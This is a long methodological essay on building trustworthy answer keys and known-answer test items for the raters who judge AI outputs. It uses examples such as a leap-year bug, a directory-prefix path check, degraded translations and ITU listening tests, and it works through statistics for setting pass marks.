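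Running a program shows whether a rater can tell what it will do. Although a programmer has to write the tests, rerunning them takes almost no effort. Failing a valid test proves that the program has a fault, but passing shows only that it works on the inputs tried. If the tests covered only 2023, 2024 and 2000, the faulty leap-year function would pass, and a rater who rejected it would be marked wrong. The tests also don't measure whether another programmer could read or maintain the code.

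A developer can also put an error into a sound output and see whether the rater finds it. Huang and colleagues made most of their hidden claims this way, with errors such as reversed causes, misattributed citations and missing qualifiers. This takes little work because the person who alters a sentence only has to confirm that the change introduced an error, not verify the rest of the sentence. Huang and colleagues later showed the students the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the students confirmed 99.3% of the verdicts. Planted errors don't test whether a rater can find the errors nobody thought to plant. The test also needs sound items. In this study, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

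If a developer knows that people wrote half the essays in a batch and a model wrote the rest, its records provide an answer key with almost no extra work. This key tests whether a rater can tell human writing from a model's, but origin is a poor guide to quality. A developer who assumes that a doctor's answer is better than a student's is again trusting an author, and will mark a rater wrong for noticing the doctor's mistake.

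Documents can settle claims about law, history or published science, and they test whether a rater can find evidence and read it properly. But Huang and colleagues report that one difficult claim may take hours to check, and their benchmark of 944 claims took over 400 hours of expert time. The evidence may also support a narrower claim than the one being tested. SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims, marks as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study cited as evidence found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also found that carriers of one rare mutation had 2.26 times the odds of breast cancer, with a wide margin of error. Newer studies can also overturn older ones, so the answer key needs a date.

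Questions about future events test a rater's ability to predict, and nobody can leak the answers beforehand. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) similarly used experimental results. It had 25 specialists in natural language processing predict, across 45 pairs of research ideas, which idea in each pair had worked better. Five specialists contributed to each prediction and together spent over 45 minutes on it. Using completed experiments avoids waiting for the outcome, but a rater may have read the results.

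The main drawback of testing raters on future events is the wait for outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 subject experts and proven forecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. When *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the first results, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rater can therefore score well at predicting events without understanding them.

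### Checking that the key is independent

Any of these facts can give way to somebody's opinion while a team is writing the answer key. The developer can check for this with four questions:

1. Who or what wrote the key?
2. Did a model draft it or filter it?
3. Would the key stay the same if the rater and the model were both wrong?
4. Could someone without the rater's expertise confirm it?

To answer the first question, the developer has to trace each verdict back to an observation or to a person's judgment. Labeling a verdict "gold" doesn't show which it came from, because gold labels are often just experts' annotations, as Harvey and colleagues note.

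A person's approval of the answer key doesn't settle the second question either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective tasks, some of them with a model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When models were graded against the assisted labels, some F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56. Using a second model as reviewer may not help. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that showing model judges an earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct verdicts to the wrong label shown.

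Filtering is harder to notice, because the finished key doesn't show the rejected items. For the true hidden claims, Huang and colleagues had a language model check that the cited source supported each claim, then had a person review the result. The remaining verdicts are probably sound, but the test excludes any true claim that the model wrongly rejected.

The third question is whether the fact would stay the same if everyone on the project, and the model, were wrong about it. If they all believed that every fourth year is a leap year, the calendar for 1900 would still have no 29 February, but a majority vote would change with the belief. A software test would change too if the programmer wrote the expected result from memory, so she should take it from a calendar.

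The fourth question keeps the test from relying on experts who vouch for one another. Confirming a fact often takes much less skill than making the judgment it tests. For example, a programmer has to think of trying 1900, but anyone can look at the result. Some good facts fail this question because few people can confirm them, as with a biopsy. In that case the developer should at least look for someone whose method differs from the rater's. A pathologist who examines tissue under a microscope won't be misled by a shadow on an X-ray, as a radiologist might be.

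Researchers who review medical tests ask similar questions. They use the QUADAS-2 checklist, reproduced in *Records Needed for Orthodontic Diagnosis and Treatment Planning*, to check whether the reference standard is likely to be correct and whether the people who interpreted it knew the result of the test under study. An earlier version, listed in *Quality and Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in TB, HIV and Malaria*, includes "incorporation bias", which arises when the result of a test forms part of the standard used to judge it.

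Here is how four candidate keys for the leap-year item would fare:

| Candidate key | Who or what wrote it | Model involvement | Same if rater and model were both wrong? | Could a non-expert confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Other raters | Possible, if they used a chatbot | No, if most share the mistake | No, only recount the votes |
| Senior reviewer's label | One expert | Possible, if she saw a suggested label | Only if she doesn't share the mistake | Only if she records evidence |
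| Hidden software test | A programmer, using a calendar | None, if no model supplied the expected result | Yes | Yes, by running it and checking the calendar |
| Reward model's verdict | A model trained on raters' verdicts | Entirely a model's | No | No |

Majority votes can look more rigorous than they are. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates judged whether models' answers matched reference answers. Each judged 3,600 answers in about six hours, or one every six seconds. Their majority verdicts agreed strongly with those of a model judge, and the researchers concluded that the judge was reliable. Many of the items were probably easy, since the students had the reference answers, but measuring agreement could not reveal a shared mistake.

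A senior reviewer can be a reasonable source of correct answers when she has evidence the rater lacks. *Surgical and Radiology Trainees' Proficiency in Reading Mammograms* used a test of 20 sets of breast X-rays. Biopsies confirmed the six cancers. For the other 14, at least two senior radiologists had agreed across two rounds of screening that there was no cancer. The second round helps because a tumour missed in the first would have had time to grow. Still, a trainee who saw a cancer that the seniors missed both times would lose a mark. Adding a second reviewer may do little if she defers to the first, as Huang and colleagues saw in their pilot when the second annotator's specialism was slightly off the topic.

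The reward model is the worst source for the answer key used to test raters, and it is likely to be wrong on the questions for which the developer most needs a key. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness.

### Settling a disagreement by checking the fact

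If a rater rejects a leap-year function and the model approves it, someone should run the function on 1900, which was not a leap year, before marking either one wrong. In general, the person who settles a dispute should decide what evidence would settle it, examine that evidence without knowing which verdict is the rater's and which is the model's, and record what she finds. She should also be allowed to conclude that both are wrong or that the evidence is insufficient.

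Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) did an early version of this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They built SAFE, a system that splits an answer into single claims and checks each one through Google searches. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then checked a random 100 of the disagreements themselves, with access to the whole internet, and found that SAFE was right on 76 and the crowd workers on 19.

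That was good evidence against treating the crowd workers' labels as truth, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to them. They had judged the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search more widely, and the people who settled the disputes had also built SAFE. The result also did not carry over to harder material. When Huang and colleagues later ran SAFE with a newer model on claims from research reports, it judged only 55.9% of them correctly.

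In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a group of language models label 160 items from each of four datasets for judging whether a short text is consistent with a source. Two of the researchers then independently judged every item on which the models and the original label differed, without seeing either label, and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. For example, one label marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee that year, an error any reader could correct.

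However, they kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so any shared errors stayed in the key. In the dataset of news summaries, the models differed from the original label on 63 of 160 items. The researchers found the label wrong on 27 of these and the models wrong on 36. The models' accuracy therefore appeared to rise from 61% to 77.5%. If $s$ is the share of items on which the label and the models were both wrong, the true figure is

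$$77.5\%-s.$$

Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the models' score but never lower it. This problem appears in the old QUADAS checklist as "partial verification".

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked the apparent errors of two models and found that 10 of o3-mini's 35 and 13 of GPT-4o's 31 were actually the human annotators' mistakes. It acknowledged that it had not rechecked the items on which models and annotators agreed, but speculated that mistakes there were very rare or nonexistent.

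Huang and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for difficult claims. After the students had judged the claims alone, they saw a model's verdicts and reasons and could revise their own. Because the researchers knew the right answer to each hidden claim, they could also count the shared errors. Converted from percentages into counts, the first round looked like this:

| Before revision | Claims | Correct after revision |
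|---|---|---|
| Student and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Student wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students ended with the right verdict on 51 of the 63 claims where they and the model had disagreed. But both were wrong on 16 of the 80 claims where they had agreed, and comparing answers did not lead the students to correct any of those errors. This error rate is probably lower on ordinary claims, since the researchers designed most of these to trick people. The students' accuracy reached 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger models, although by then they had considered the same claims four times.

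The same study also rechecked disputes in older datasets. In ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, specialists who saw neither verdict sided with the model on 28 of 30 sampled disputes. But they were allowed to use chatbots and could have picked up the model's mistakes from them. In SciFact, which records the evidence for each label, the evidence failed to support the label in 12 of 29 disputes. Experts could not resolve seven of the other 17 and sided with the model on only four of the remaining ten.

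A developer who resolves disagreements between a rater and a model should therefore also check a random sample of the items on which they agree. The sample has to be fairly large to show that shared errors are rare. Even if a sample of 50 contains no shared errors, the true rate among agreed items could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

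Developers also need raters for judgments that no fact can settle, such as whether a program's design is sensible or an explanation will confuse a beginner. Raters who pass a test on checkable items may still make these judgments poorly.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. Someone who can't see why 1900 breaks the function is unlikely to foresee how a larger program will handle odd inputs. But a rater can pass by following a routine, such as trying extreme values or redoing the sums, that doesn't help them judge a design. Checkable items also tend to be narrow. Huang and colleagues chose true claims of limited scope, such as a specific statistic, because they could verify such claims. Broad claims are harder to verify, so researchers leave them out of tests, and raters may be worse at judging them for the same reason.

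Breast screening provides some evidence of how well a test score predicts performance at work, even when the task is the same. According to an abstract from *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, everyone who reads screening X-rays in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues test sets of 60 cases twice a year. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in an abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, compared 533 readers' results on the test with their real work over three years. For both the test and the real work, they calculated the share of women recalled by each reader for further examination who turned out to have cancer.

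They report a "strong, positive correlation", but a Kendall's tau-b of 0.141 is weak. Ignoring ties, it means that for two readers picked at random, the one with the better test result also has the better real-life result about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a later abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) sorted 447 readers into four groups by their real-life detection and recall rates. Readers who found many cancers scored significantly higher on the test than those who did poorly on both measures, but the reported statistics imply that the grouping explains only about 4% of the variation in test scores.

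These figures may understate the connection, because all the readers were already qualified, which narrows the range of ability, and their real-life results are noisy. *Look how far we have come* explains that only about 8 to 15 in every 1,000 women screened in rich countries have cancer, so it can take years to collect enough cases to judge one reader. A smaller study of 41 readers, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, found a correlation of 0.69 between the share of cancers a reader caught on the test and the later change in her real-life detection rate, but this measures improvement rather than initial ability. In all three studies, both the test and the job were reading mammograms. A developer who infers a rater's competence in software design from a test on coding faults is making a much larger inference.

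A developer could gather evidence for that step by testing raters on tasks that are less and less like the original one. She might start with faults that a test can expose, move on to designs whose weaknesses were discovered only after months of use, and see whether the same people do well on both. The raters must not know how the designs turned out. If scores on the first task predict scores on the second, that is some evidence that the inference extends to designs with no known outcome. Otherwise, the developer has little reason to rely on it.

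The forecasting tournament allows a similar test over time. So far, people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions does not correlate significantly with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so picking out the most accurate short-term forecasters would not settle the long-term dispute. Forecasting skill may still carry over to long-term questions, because nobody yet knows whose beliefs about 2100 are right. More questions resolve in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over the first few years are also accurate over eight years.

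## Building test items with known answers

Planting a defect in a sound output is a reliable way to make a known-answer item, or golden question, because the key then doesn't rest on anybody's skill at spotting errors. The work goes in this order:

1. Take an output and verify against an independent fact that it is sound.
2. Plant one defect, and record its type, its place and how serious it is.
3. Ask someone else to confirm that it is a defect.
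4. Match the two versions in length and style.
5. Add outputs that nobody has damaged.
6. Mix everything into the rater's ordinary work.

### A coding item from start to finish

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reproduces a ChatGPT mistake that suits such a test. A user asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path began with the text `/safedir`. The path `/safedir_old/payroll.txt` passes that check even though it leads to a different directory.

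A test writer who wants to use this mistake first needs a version without it:

```python
import os

SAFE_DIR = os.path.realpath("/safedir")

def open_safe(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not real.startswith(SAFE_DIR + "/"):
        raise PermissionError("File is outside the safe directory")
    return open(real)
```

The call to `realpath` works out where a path really leads, following any links and any `..` steps on the way. The function then compares the result with the directory's name plus a slash. To make the defective twin, the writer deletes `+ "/"` and changes nothing else. She then runs both versions on four paths:

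| Path | Correct behaviour | Sound version | Defective twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | Open | Opens | Opens |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/safedir/link`, which points to `/etc/passwd` | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/safedir_old/payroll.txt` | Refuse | Refuses | Opens |

Only the last path separates them. A rater who knows the two famous tricks, `..` and links, and stops there will approve the twin.

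The item writer records the type of defect (a check that wrongly allows access to a neighbouring directory), the path that exposes it, and its severity. Severity matters because raters usually judge whole answers. This defect lets a user read private files, which outweighs almost anything else in the answer. If she had only made the error message vaguer, a sensible rater might still prefer the altered answer for other reasons, and the item would have no single correct verdict.

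A second person should then run both versions, given to them unlabelled and with the specification, because the person who planted the bug is a poor judge of her own work. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the buggy code, including one made from their own descriptions, which they typically rated more highly than independent raters did. A more experienced reviewer checked a sample of the ratings, but the paper describes no step in which a second person confirmed each bug.

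Verifying the sound version usually takes longer than planting the defect, because somebody has to rule out every other fault that matters. An earlier rater's approval isn't enough. McAleese and colleagues ran a critique-writing model on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the model claimed to have found a problem, other contractors saw the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the 24% may be sound answers that contractors marked down because the critique was persuasive, but even 6% would put a lot of mistakes into an answer key.

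### Twins, controls and ordinary work

The two versions of `open_safe` differ by only six characters, so raters can't use length or style to tell which one is defective. But a rater who saw them side by side would notice the difference and only have to think about a slash, which would make a hard item fairly easy. If raters normally compare two answers, the writer should pair the defective twin with a different sound solution, pair the sound twin with a different defective one, and give the two pairs to different people. If they normally judge one answer at a time, half of them should get the defective twin and the other half the sound one.

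Correct twins also serve as controls, because a rater who rejects any code containing `startswith` will wrongly reject them. The writer can also make harmless edits, such as renaming a variable in an otherwise unedited answer, so that signs of editing don't imply a fault.

A test without controls can badly mislead, as a study of legal citations shows. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took citations from US court documents and altered them at three levels of difficulty. The easiest alteration replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the next replaced it with another case cited in the same document, and the hardest kept the right case but changed the page number. Language models then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. On court opinions, they caught at least 94% of the unrelated cases but only 37–61% of the wrong pages.

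GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages (60.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 the fewest (36.5%). But GPT-4o also rejected 34.9% of the valid citations, while Opus 4.6 rejected only 4.1%. On a test with equal numbers of wrong pages and valid citations, Opus 4.6 would have scored higher than GPT-4o, with 66% correct compared to 63%.

Test items should appear in the same interface and format as the rater's other work, at irregular intervals. The developer should tell raters that some items are checks, but not which ones. The developer should also flag these items in the database. Otherwise, a deliberately insecure function that a careless rater approved could end up in the training data.

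### Degraded pairs

Planting defects by hand is slow. In the 2010s, a group of machine-translation researchers used a program to plant them when screening workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker scored a batch of 100 translations, one per screen, on a slider from 0 to 100. For ten of the translations, the batch also contained a damaged copy, at least 40 screens away from the original. If workers were scoring accuracy of meaning, the program deleted a run of words from the copy, taking four from a sentence of nine to 15 words and about a fifth of any sentence longer than 20. If they were scoring fluency, it copied two words to somewhere they didn't belong. Another ten translations appeared twice unchanged.

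The repeats are needed because people rarely put a slider in the same place twice. If a worker's scores vary by ten points between repeats of the same item, a drop of eight points on a damaged copy means little. For each worker, the researchers used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare the drops on damaged copies with the differences between repeats, and kept the worker's scores if the drops were significantly larger at $p<0.05$.

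For a worker who has completed one batch, the test compares each of the ten drops with each of the ten repeat differences, making 100 comparisons. If the damage had no effect on her scores, the drop would be larger in about 50 of them. She passes if it is larger in at least 73 (ignoring ties). Because the test compares each worker with herself, a harsh marker and a generous one have the same chance of passing.

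Many workers failed the test. On Spanish-to-English translations, 94 of 319 passed for meaning and 54 of 102 for fluency. On English-to-Spanish, 21 of 45 passed for meaning and 22 of 37 for fluency. The researchers thought some of those who failed were working in good faith but lacked the reading skills, so they withheld payment only from workers who had plainly clicked at random or been extremely careless. The test can't distinguish workers who lack the skills from those who don't try, since both fail to lower their scores when they should.

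The design also requires little knowledge from raters. Anyone who reads attentively will notice that a fifth of a sentence is missing, especially with a correct translation displayed above it, as these workers had when they rated meaning. Because the program deletes words at random, one item may lose a "not" and another only a "very", so the amount of damage varies a great deal between items. For AI outputs, the design is a good way to find raters who can't or won't read the answers. To test whether raters understand tax law or file permissions, a developer still needs somebody to plant defects in the substance.

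### Hidden references

Audio engineers also hide a sample that has nothing wrong with it. In a listening test under the International Telecommunication Union's standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), listeners hear the original recording, labelled as such, and grade a set of unlabelled versions from 0 to 100. Most of these versions come from the systems under test, but one is an exact copy of the original and two are "anchors", copies without the higher frequencies.

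After the test, the engineers exclude any listener who graded the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, because that listener heard faults that weren't there. They also exclude anyone who graded the better of the two anchors above 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, because that person missed real faults.

The number of mistakes a listener can make without being excluded depends on the length of the test. ITU suggests using about 1.5 times as many excerpts as systems, with a minimum of five. With eight systems and 12 excerpts, a listener can misjudge the hidden original once (8%) but not twice (17%). With five excerpts, one mistake (20%) excludes her.

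The idea also works well for raters who rank several answers at once. The developer can put a verified solution among answers that each contain a known serious error, and any rater who ranks it below one of them has made a mistake. The test is less convincing when the other answers are merely clumsier, because a verified answer can be correct but badly explained, whereas an exact copy of a recording can't be worse than the original.

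### Whether planted defects resemble real ones

The errors that people plant in test items differ from the errors that models make, which are the ones raters need to find. McAleese and colleagues used two collections of faulty code, one with bugs that contractors had planted and one with ChatGPT's own bugs that contractors had noticed during ordinary rating. The planted bugs were more serious on average and harder for people to catch. However, the second collection contained only bugs that somebody had already caught, so this result doesn't show that a model's own bugs are easy to find.

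The more worrying difference is in the kinds of bug. The researchers trained their critique-writing model mostly on planted bugs, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. A rater who practises on planted defects, or gradually learns which ones the developer tends to plant, could also start to miss the types that are rarely planted. One warning sign is that a rater scores well on hidden items, but users or later reviewers keep finding other types of fault in the work she passed.

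One remedy is to plant defects copied from errors that models have made, as in the `open_safe` example. Another is to use model-written code with its original errors. In a side experiment, McAleese and colleagues took hard problems from programming competitions, sampled many solutions from ChatGPT, and paired one that passed the problem's software tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The software tests supplied the known answers, so this method works only where such tests exist. Finding a correct solution to the hardest problems also took a great many samples.

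Verma first asked a language model to plant the defects by subtly altering a legal passage so that one citation no longer supported it. The model often changed text that belonged to other citations or introduced unrelated faults, which made the items useless. Swapping cases and page numbers by a fixed rule left the rest of the passage intact. Models have improved since some of these experiments, and a newer one may do better, but someone still has to confirm that each edit made only the intended change.

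### Items that a rater can pass without the competence

Some items are so easy that they test only whether raters are careful. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, hid answers to a different request among the pairs that their crowdworkers judged. The workers rated these answers below the others more than 97% of the time. The check was meant only to test care, and it worked, but a rater can see that an answer is off topic without knowing anything about the subject.

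In the same check, the workers also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although putting an answer under the wrong request affects neither its accuracy nor its consistency. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the answer and then found faults to match. So a rater may reject an answer with a planted factual error because she dislikes something else about it. Asking her to locate the error, or to give an input on which the code fails, addresses this problem and makes a guess much less likely to succeed.

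To check whether an item is too easy, the developer can try it on a few careful people who lack the competence it is meant to test. For the `open_safe` item, these might be good proofreaders who can't program. If they do clearly better than chance, the item is testing something other than programming.

Items can also be too subtle. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to check that a critique-writing model missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and models to find. Unlike golden questions picked by a reward model, these items took their answer key from the edit that planted the bug, so the model affected only the difficulty. The contractors who later reviewed the code reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.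 They still caught far fewer planted bugs than either ChatGPT or the specialised model did. The researchers blamed short reviews first, then gaps in knowledge (such as of particular Python libraries), and then the difficulty of the bugs.

A missed defect can therefore reflect too little care or too little knowledge, and the developer can find out which by adding a second stage. After the rater approves the defective twin, the developer shows her the line with `startswith` and asks whether it does what the specification requires. If she now spots the problem with the neighbouring directory on her own, she had the knowledge but didn't look hard enough. If she still sees nothing wrong, she lacked the knowledge, and more time wouldn't have helped.

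Raters can take an answer's tone as a clue to whether it is correct. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors that crowdworkers reported with their own labels. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers concede that their labels were not strictly unbiased, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is consistent with Bai and colleagues' reward model preferring the fluent wrong answer about presidential electors.

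Defective answers can end up differing in tone from sound ones, because a person who inserts a false sentence may hedge it a little without noticing. If every sound answer is confident and every defective one hesitant, a rater who judges purely by tone scores 100%. To prevent this, the test writer can produce a confident and a hesitant version of each answer, so that each combination of quality and tone makes up a quarter of the items. The same rater then scores 50%, and her errors follow a recognisable pattern, since she rejects the hesitant sound answers and accepts the confident defective ones.

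McAleese and colleagues checked for other traces by training models to tell damaged code from undamaged code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious mark. Larger models did better, but they may have done so by finding the bugs rather than traces of the edits. A developer can run a similar check without training a model by asking a colleague to sort the items into "altered" and "untouched" after a five-second glance at each. If the colleague does much better than chance, raters can probably do the same.

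Test items also leak, because raters talk to one another and some keep notes. The usual signs are that scores rise on old items but not on new ones of the same type, that raters answer the old items much faster, or that several raters give the same explanation in the same words. Pairing each flawed item with a sound version offers some protection, because a rater working from a list that says "reject the file-opening function" will also reject the sound version. Changing the directory name is easy but fools only raters who search for the exact text. The developer eventually has to retire old items and write new ones.

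A rater can also paste the item into a chatbot. In McAleese and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors did, so a rater who relied on it in 2024 could already have outscored her honest colleagues. The machine-translation researchers displayed their texts as images to keep out automated workers, but current models read images easily. If the test is meant to measure the rater's own competence, at least part of it should be supervised.

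### Wrong keys

A wrong key penalises raters who know better, just as a mistaken model or majority does. Comparing the key with experts' verdicts shows where they differ, but not which is wrong. Verma had three legal analysts with litigation experience label 23 citations from each of two collections without seeing the key. On average, they matched it 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for legal briefs, though individual figures ranged from 69.6% to 95.7%. Verma was testing the key and took the result as support for it, but someone who already trusted the key could take the same figures as evidence that the lowest-scoring analyst is not very good. The key labelled every original citation valid and every altered one invalid. Verma acknowledges that an altered citation may still support the claim by chance, so the only way to settle a given case is to check the cited page.

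ITU's listening standard tells engineers not to exclude anyone on the basis of an excerpt if more than 25% of listeners grade its better anchor above 90, because removing the high frequencies may not have damaged that excerpt much. This rule is sensible for experienced listeners and a physical difference that most of them should hear, but it needs changing for knowledge items. If 60% of raters approve the defective `open_safe`, most likely they don't see the problem, and dropping the item would remove one of the most useful questions in the test. Someone should instead run the code again when an item has a high failure rate, or when the raters with the best scores on other items tend to miss it and the weakest tend to get it right.

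Raters themselves are well placed to notice a bad key, if they have a way to say so. Explaining the items to them afterwards, as Huang and colleagues did, is a cheap check, but it uses up the items, and people who have just heard an explanation may defer to it. A developer who wants to reuse items can collect objections beforehand:

1. Ask every rater, on every item, for a reason that somebody could check, such as an input on which the code fails or the page that contradicts a claim. She then states her case before she knows which items count, and nobody has to show her the key.
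2. Pull out each item on which a rater departed from the key and gave such a reason.
3. Give her reason and the planter's to a third person, without saying whose is whose, and have that person run the code or read the source.
4. If the key is wrong, correct it and mark the item again for everyone who took it, including those who had gained from the mistake. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, drop the item for everyone.
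5. If several items by the same planter turn out to be wrong, recheck the rest of that planter's items.

As with disputes between a rater and a model, the third person should also check a random sample of the items that nobody challenged.

The sound version of `open_safe` could itself fail such a challenge. Suppose a security specialist judges it on its own and rejects it because it checks the path before opening the file, so another program with access to `/safedir` could replace the file with a link to `/etc/passwd` in between. The third person can confirm that she is right by adding a pause between the two steps and making the swap. The four paths in the table would never have exposed this, because nothing changed on the disk while the function ran. The specialist should get the mark, and the writer can keep the item by adding to the specification that no other program changes files while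 the function is running.

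## Scoring the test and setting the pass mark

A rater who gets 32 out of 40 known-answer items right has scored 80%, but 40 items are a small sample of the work she would do. Her accuracy on all such work could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. This range is a 95% Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

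where $\hat p$ is the share she got right, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96. The interval contains every true accuracy that would make her score unsurprising. Someone who is really 65% accurate gets 26 items right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 32 is about as lucky a score as the interval allows.

If the job needs 75% accuracy, this test hasn't shown that she has it. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items. With 128 right out of 160, the interval is 73% to 85%.

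Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For a rater with 20 out of 20, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which leaves no uncertainty after only 20 items. The Wilson interval gives 84% to 100%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) advises against the Wald interval because it works badly near 0% and 100%, and recommends an exact interval, which for 32 out of 40 is 64% to 91%.

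Klie and colleagues were writing about experts who inspect a sample of finished labels, where the same problem arises. They found only a few projects that reported an error rate, and none gave an interval. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated views of a shared world, inspects 20% of each batch of labels and has someone else redo the batch if more than 10% of the inspected labels are wrong. Because the sample is small, a batch of 100 labels with 15 wrong would still pass about 38% of the time.

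All these intervals assume the items are independent. Ten questions about the same faulty function are closer to one item than to ten, because a rater who misunderstands the function will probably get most of them wrong.

### Guessing and retakes

On items with two answer choices, a rater who guesses gets half right on average. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, she has a 2.1% chance of passing. If she can try five times with fresh items, the chance that she passes at least once is $1-(1-0.021)^5$, or about 10%. A site that attracts 1,000 guessers would admit about 20 of them if each had one attempt and about 100 if each had five.

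Retakes are an even bigger problem with mediocre raters:

| True accuracy | 15 out of 20, one attempt | 15 out of 20, up to five attempts | 30 out of 40, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 25% | 76% | 12% |
| 85% | 93% | nearly 100% | 97% |

If raters are allowed five attempts, three quarters of those who are right only 65% of the time will pass. A single 40-item test with the same percentage pass mark keeps most of them out and rejects fewer good raters. A developer who allows a second attempt should therefore combine the two scores instead of discarding the first. Reusing the same items would be even worse, since raters can look up the answers between attempts.

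Guessing also inflates the scores of people who pass honestly. If a rater knows the answer to a share $k$ of two-way items and guesses at random on the rest, her expected accuracy is $k+\frac{1-k}{2}$, so an accuracy of 80% means she knows about 60% of the answers. Items with four possible verdicts reduce the problem, because someone guessing at random would get at least 15 out of 20 right only about four times in a million.

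### Choosing the mark

A developer can't set the pass mark from test scores alone. In *Standard Setting 101*, which discusses US bar exams, Kane and Kane (2018) say that people choose a passing score rather than discover it, so it should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose with acceptable downsides. If the score is too low, clients get bad lawyers, and if it is too high, competent people can't practise law and legal help becomes scarcer.

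There may be no clear gap between competent and incompetent raters at which to set the pass mark. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, and found that annotators ranged continuously from more to less consistent, with no separate group of bad ones. This measured consistency rather than competence, but I see no reason to expect a clearer gap in competence.

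The costs can still narrow the choice. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that poor raters are right 70% of the time and good ones 90%, and that everyone takes a test of 40 items:

| Pass mark | Poor raters admitted | Good raters rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| 33 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| 34 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| 35 | 0.9% | 20.6% |

Write $\pi$ for the share of applicants who are poor, $C_A$ for the cost of admitting a poor rater and $C_R$ for the cost of rejecting a good one. The developer should admit an applicant with score $k$ when

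$$\frac{P(k\mid\text{good})}{P(k\mid\text{poor})}>\frac{\pi\,C_A}{(1-\pi)\,C_R}.$$

Each extra correct answer multiplies the left side by about 3.9. If half the applicants are poor raters and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best pass mark is 33.

They rarely cost the same. Say each rater will judge 1,000 items. A poor one makes 200 more mistakes than a good one, and if each costs £1 to put right, admitting him costs £200. Rejecting a good rater might cost £20, the price of finding and testing another. The best mark is then 35, with an expected cost of about £290 per 100 applicants, compared with £340 at 34 and £400 at 36. If only a fifth of applicants are poor, it drops to 34. (A developer who collects one verdict per comparison may never find the mistakes, so £1 each could be far too low.)

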